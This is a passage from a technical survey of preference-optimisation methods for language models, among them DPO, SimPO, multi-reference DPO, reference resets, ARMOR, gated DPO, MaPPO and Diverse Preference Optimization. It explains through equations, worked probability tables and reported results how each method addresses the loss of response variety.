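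One of their hardest pairs suggests another reason. A user who has asked about VPN services says they will check a review site. The rejected reply is "You're welcome." and the preferred one is a long paragraph of further advice. The short reply's log-probability under the reference model is 458 nats higher, mostly because it is short. To rank this pair correctly, a model would have to make one particular paragraph more likely than "You're welcome.", which no good conversational model would do. In cases like this, the reference term keeps the model from being trained towards a poor target.

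The experiment used one model size and one dataset, and the researchers did not measure variety.

### Training without a reference

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference altogether. Its loss, which *MDPO* (2025) also sets out, compares average log-probabilities per token:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \delta\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens and δ is the target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The aim is to train on the quantity that guides generation, because under DPO one response can have a higher implicit reward than another and still be less likely.

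When raters split evenly between two responses, the DPO loss is lowest if the policy keeps the reference's odds between them. SimPO's loss is lowest if both responses have the same average log-probability per token, so two responses of equal length would become equally likely. In theory, SimPO therefore removes the reference's bias toward some responses over others in its training pairs.

Removing the reference also reduces control over the model's other behavior. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, so dropping it lets the policy exploit a reward model, as happened in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments. In DPO, the reference acts only on the responses in the pairs, so its protection is weaker and less direct. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that SimPO's deterioration with longer training is due more to its per-token margin than to the missing reference.

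*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives memory as the practical reason to use SimPO. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 to 140 gigabytes less memory without a reference, but the guide warns that the model also has more freedom to collapse or drift. DPO can also save this memory if a developer computes the reference's log-probabilities in a separate pass before training. *SimPO* acknowledges this in a footnote but notes that it is not standard practice.

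### Several references

If one reference model has narrow preferences, adding others with different preferences might balance them. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, start from an objective with a weighted KL penalty towards each of several references. They considered an exact solution too difficult and optimised a lower bound, which leads to DPO with a single combined reference:

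$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \left(\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean. However, the original objective has a simple exact solution. Because the weights sum to 1, the penalties add up to a single KL penalty towards the weighted geometric mean of the references.

The choice of mean affects which answers remain likely. Suppose that one reference gives the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, and a second gives them 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50. With equal weights and a reward that eliminates wrong answers, the geometric mean gives each answer a probability of one third. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two probabilities, so it gives A and C 22% each and B 57%, even though neither reference favoured B.

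Two further rules limit how much the additional references can contribute. The first prevents unstable training by keeping the log-probability from each additional reference within a certain percentage of the starting model's. The second gives more weight to whichever model separates the two responses in a pair more sharply.

In tests on three small preference datasets, the method beat DPO in all six comparisons. On the hardest dataset, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 61.3% in one comparison and from 52.2% to 56.0% in the other. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. It doesn't measure whether the model's samples improved or became more varied.

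### Resetting the reference

With a fixed reference, a strong penalty holds the policy too close to the starting model, while a weak one lets the best response become extremely rare during training, as the coverage-collapse theorem shows. Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong and updating the reference. Their scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, repeatedly copies the current policy as the new reference and trains until the policy is close to the optimum for that reference.

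They prove that this preserves coverage if every round ends close enough to its own optimum. With $C$ for the base model's coverage and $T$ for the number of rounds, the KL divergence from that optimum must be at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\,\log(eT)}.$$

The final policy's average reward is then within $\beta\log(2C)/T$ of the maximum. On most prompts, the policy is at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response after every round.

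The condition is demanding. With a coverage of 6 and β = 1, ending within 0.01 of the maximum takes 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. "Most prompts" then means at least 80%. Huang and colleagues show that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, and the squared-loss method behind the Kimi models, can meet the requirement in a reasonable number of steps. They prove this only for models that learn weights on fixed features, with a reward linear in the same features. In that setting, the number of steps for the simplified PPO grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, where ε is the permitted shortfall. With a fixed reference, the number of steps can grow exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

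Finishing each round matters for variety because a complete round preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. The penalty has no gradient until the policy has moved away from the reference, so a developer who reset the reference after every gradient step would be training with no penalty, and the bias towards likely answers would build up. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch of samples, and Huang and colleagues recommend solving each round more fully than that.

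Even with complete rounds, small differences in reward accumulate from one reset to the next, as they do under any moving reference. The coverage guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies only to optimal responses.

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches only in a small simulation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a single reset of the reference on a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about to decline, then made that checkpoint the new reference and continued training with a penalty. Values of β between 0.001 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 stopped both the decline and the improvement.

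They also found that stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse KL, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. This suggests that the policy had lost responses the reference still gave. The researchers attribute this loss to the reverse KL being mode-seeking. The small penalty for a full collapse when β is small would also help to explain it.

Their remedy adds one correct response from the reference model to every group of samples. In the example with answers A to D, this response would be A 81% of the time, B 16% and C 3%. It would therefore counteract exaggeration of the reference model's odds, but it would not make A, B and C equally likely.

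The method also replaces the policy's probabilities in the GRPO-style update with those of a mixture of the policy and the reference. This relaxes the usual limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a token that the reference favours. For example, if the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.30, equal mixing and a 20% limit let the policy's probability rise to 0.072 before clipping stops the increase, compared with 0.012 without mixing. The ARMOR team report that accuracy kept improving over longer training. They averaged accuracy over 32 samples per question, so a model could raise it by repeating one correct solution.

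### Softening the push on rejected responses

The squeezing effect is worst when training pushes down a response that is already improbable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push in exactly this case. They multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(k\,[\,p(y_l) - \tau\,]\big)$$

Here $p(y_l)$ summarises how likely the rejected response currently is, τ is a threshold and $k$, set to 50, makes the transition sharp. One version uses the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. The other uses their 10th percentile, with τ = 0.005. The gradient computation treats the gate as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the gate.

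*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the same term by the gap between the two responses' rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the responses are almost equally good, training pushes down the rejected one's probability only weakly.

The next table applies both ideas to the earlier squeezing example, treating each option as a one-token response and rejecting the fourth.

| | Share of the push applied | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
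|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No softening | 100% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gate, τ = 0.10 | 8% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gate, τ = 0.005 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| MaPPO, reward gap 0.04 | 4% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MaPPO, reward gap 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first gate almost eliminates squeezing, but the second has little effect because 0.05 is well above its threshold. Even when a rejected response's probability is near zero, the second gate applies 44% of the push. MaPPO removes squeezing only when the two responses have similar rewards. A rejected response that is very bad and improbable gets nearly the full push, even though squeezing is worst in that case.

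The gate also changes the result of a full DPO step, which raises the preferred response as well as lowering the rejected one. Suppose training prefers the second option and rejects the fourth. After an ungated step of size 1, the first option is still more likely than the second, with probability 0.53 against 0.41. With the first gate, the second option overtakes it, with 0.50 against 0.40. The updates from the preferred and rejected responses no longer cancel, so the step resembles supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, which takes probability mainly from the model's current most likely response.

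Mouiche and Bahi trained four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters on two preference datasets. These are their results for the smallest, Pythia-410M, as changes in log-probability in nats.

| | Margin between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
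| Gated DPO, τ = 0.10 | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, τ = 0.005 | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

IPO and Cal-DPO are existing variants of DPO that aim for a limited margin instead of widening it indefinitely. They prevented most of the damage without a gate, so much of DPO's problem in this model came from widening the margin too far. The first gate still did better than IPO at the same margin, so it does more than stop training early. Limiting the margin can also leave the ranking wrong even when the loss reaches zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens when IPO's target margin is smaller than the reference's lead for the rejected response.

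With the gate, the preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Standard DPO's effect on them varied greatly. On one dataset, their log-probability fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so standard DPO does not always cause severe squeezing, and models of similar size can differ widely.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which includes the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, worked less well here than the gate. In Pythia-410M, it reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated responses from 27.6 to 20.3 nats, but the log-probability of preferred responses still fell.

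The evidence that gating improves generated text is thin. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged responses to 30 prompts, and the gated models won 52% to 69% of the time across 32 sets of comparisons. With 30 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the 32 sets are not independent because they reuse the same prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not measure how much repeated samples varied.

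MaPPO has stronger benchmark results. It raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 18.2% with DPO to 30.6%. Lan and colleagues also give an example that shows its limits. Two responses correctly say that a printer takes 12 minutes to print 200 pages, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the preferred response's log-probability from −14 to −122, while MaPPO raised it slightly, to −10. But MaPPO still lowered the other response's log-probability from −43 to −321, which made an equally correct answer almost impossible to generate.

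### Choosing rare good responses

Standard preference training often uses the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, even if the preferred response is already common. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how these pairs are chosen but keeps the DPO loss. For each prompt, the method samples a pool of responses, scores them with a reward model, and forms one group near the top of the score range and another near the bottom. The preferred response is the most unusual in the top group, and the rejected response is the most common in the bottom group.

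A response can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains words that are rare in the pool, or because another language model judges it different from the other responses. The last two criteria depend on the rest of the pool, so they supply some of the information that, as Christiano pointed out, ordinary reward models lack.

One DPO step of size 1 on the example with correct answers A, B and C shows how much the choice of pair matters.

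| | A | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| A preferred to D | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C preferred to D | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| C preferred to A | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The last row is relevant when all valid responses have the same reward, as in the team's first experiment. Preferring a rare valid response to a common one reduces repetition quickly but can also make wrong answers more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore added ordinary pairs in which a valid response was preferred to an invalid one.

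In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The untuned model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The team generated 10,000 people with each trained model and measured distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid outputs. With the method and DPO both trained on fresh samples, the best version of the method raised this share, averaged over the three attributes, by up to 30% over the starting model and 46% over DPO. The most common names and occupations also became more evenly distributed, so the gain did not come only from additional rare answers.

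The method worked better when the researchers drew new samples throughout training. Pairs chosen in advance keep promoting answers that were rare at the start, even after they have become common. Ordinary DPO, however, lost more variety with new samples, since each new set of pairs came from a model whose answers were already less varied.

In a second task, the model had to give five keywords for a story with a given title. The researchers report a 75% increase in variety with similar win rates. Five keywords are much easier to compare than five stories, but the result doesn't show that full stories would have different plots.

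The method ignores differences in reward within the top group, so a small typicality bias among raters would have little influence there. Like MARA, it is vulnerable to errors in the reward. If the reward model scores a strange, bad response highly, that response is likely to be the most unusual in the top group, and training will promote it.

### A bonus for unlikely correct answers

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes a similar change to GRPO, to counter its bias towards answers that are already likely. The correction ranks the $G$ samples for a prompt from most likely (rank 0) to least likely, and reduces the reward of likely correct answers:

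$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

In a group of 16 samples, a correct answer keeps 75% of its reward if it is the most likely and 98% if it is the least likely. A wrong answer still gets no reward.

At first, this weakens the bias towards common answers but does not reverse it. If A's reward falls to 0.75 and B and C still earn 1, the first policy-gradient step raises A's logit 2.5 times as much as B's, compared with five times under equal rewards. A's logit starts to fall only once wrong answers are less than a third as common as B and C combined.

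The correction may matter most on easy prompts. When all 16 samples are correct, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from them, because every reward equals the group's average. With the bonus, the rewards differ slightly, and GRPO's normalisation scales these small differences up to the usual size. Training can then keep shifting probability from common correct answers to rare ones. The formula may also favour longer solutions, because it ranks samples by total probability, which is usually lower for longer text.

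Other work suggests changing which samples training learns from. *CoRPO* (2025) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that penalising wrong answers alone improved pass@k at every $k$, while reinforcing correct answers alone reduced diversity. The expected policy-gradient step cannot explain this contrast, because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant and so give the same expected step. The difference must come from something the expected step leaves out, such as sampling noise or shared parameters. Reinforcing a sampled answer moves probability to that answer, whereas penalising a wrong one also raises the probability of correct answers that were not sampled.

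### What the methods require and which causes they address

| Method | What it needs beyond ordinary training | Cause of lost variety it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with $s$ below 1 | Nothing | The reference's odds in the optimum |
| SimPO | Nothing, and no reference model | The reference's odds, on the training pairs |
| Several references | Log-probabilities from each reference | One reference's particular preferences |
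| Reference resets | Fresh samples, rewards and long rounds | Good responses becoming rare during training |
| ARMOR | Fresh samples from two models and a correctness check | Loss of the reference's correct responses |
| Gated DPO | A threshold that may need tuning | Squeezing by improbable rejected responses |
| MaPPO | Reward scores for both responses | Excessive pushes on nearly equal pairs |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | A pool of samples, reward scores and a measure of difference | Pairs that favour common good responses |
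| Bonus for unlikely answers | Fresh samples, a correctness check and log-probabilities | Policy-gradient bias towards common answers |

The methods that need the least compute work on existing preference pairs and cannot make a good response more likely if it is missing from those pairs. Methods that draw new samples can, but only if the response appears among them. A response with a probability of 2% appears at least once in 87% of pools of 100 samples but in only 28% of groups of 16.

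Some of the corrections also have opposing effects. Reference resets and ARMOR's extra samples help preserve the reference's odds among correct answers, so they would not help if the SFT model were already repetitive. Lowering $s$ or choosing rare responses changes those odds, but does not improve the reference model's ability to produce alternatives.

The results for gated DPO, MaPPO, the use of several references, ARMOR and Diverse Preference Optimization come from the teams that proposed these methods. The MaPPO team tested several model families and sizes, while the other teams used models of at most about 8 billion parameters. SimPO has had more outside scrutiny, including from Li and colleagues. Among these experiments, only those on Diverse Preference Optimization directly counted how many different answers a model gave, and only for short answers from a single model.
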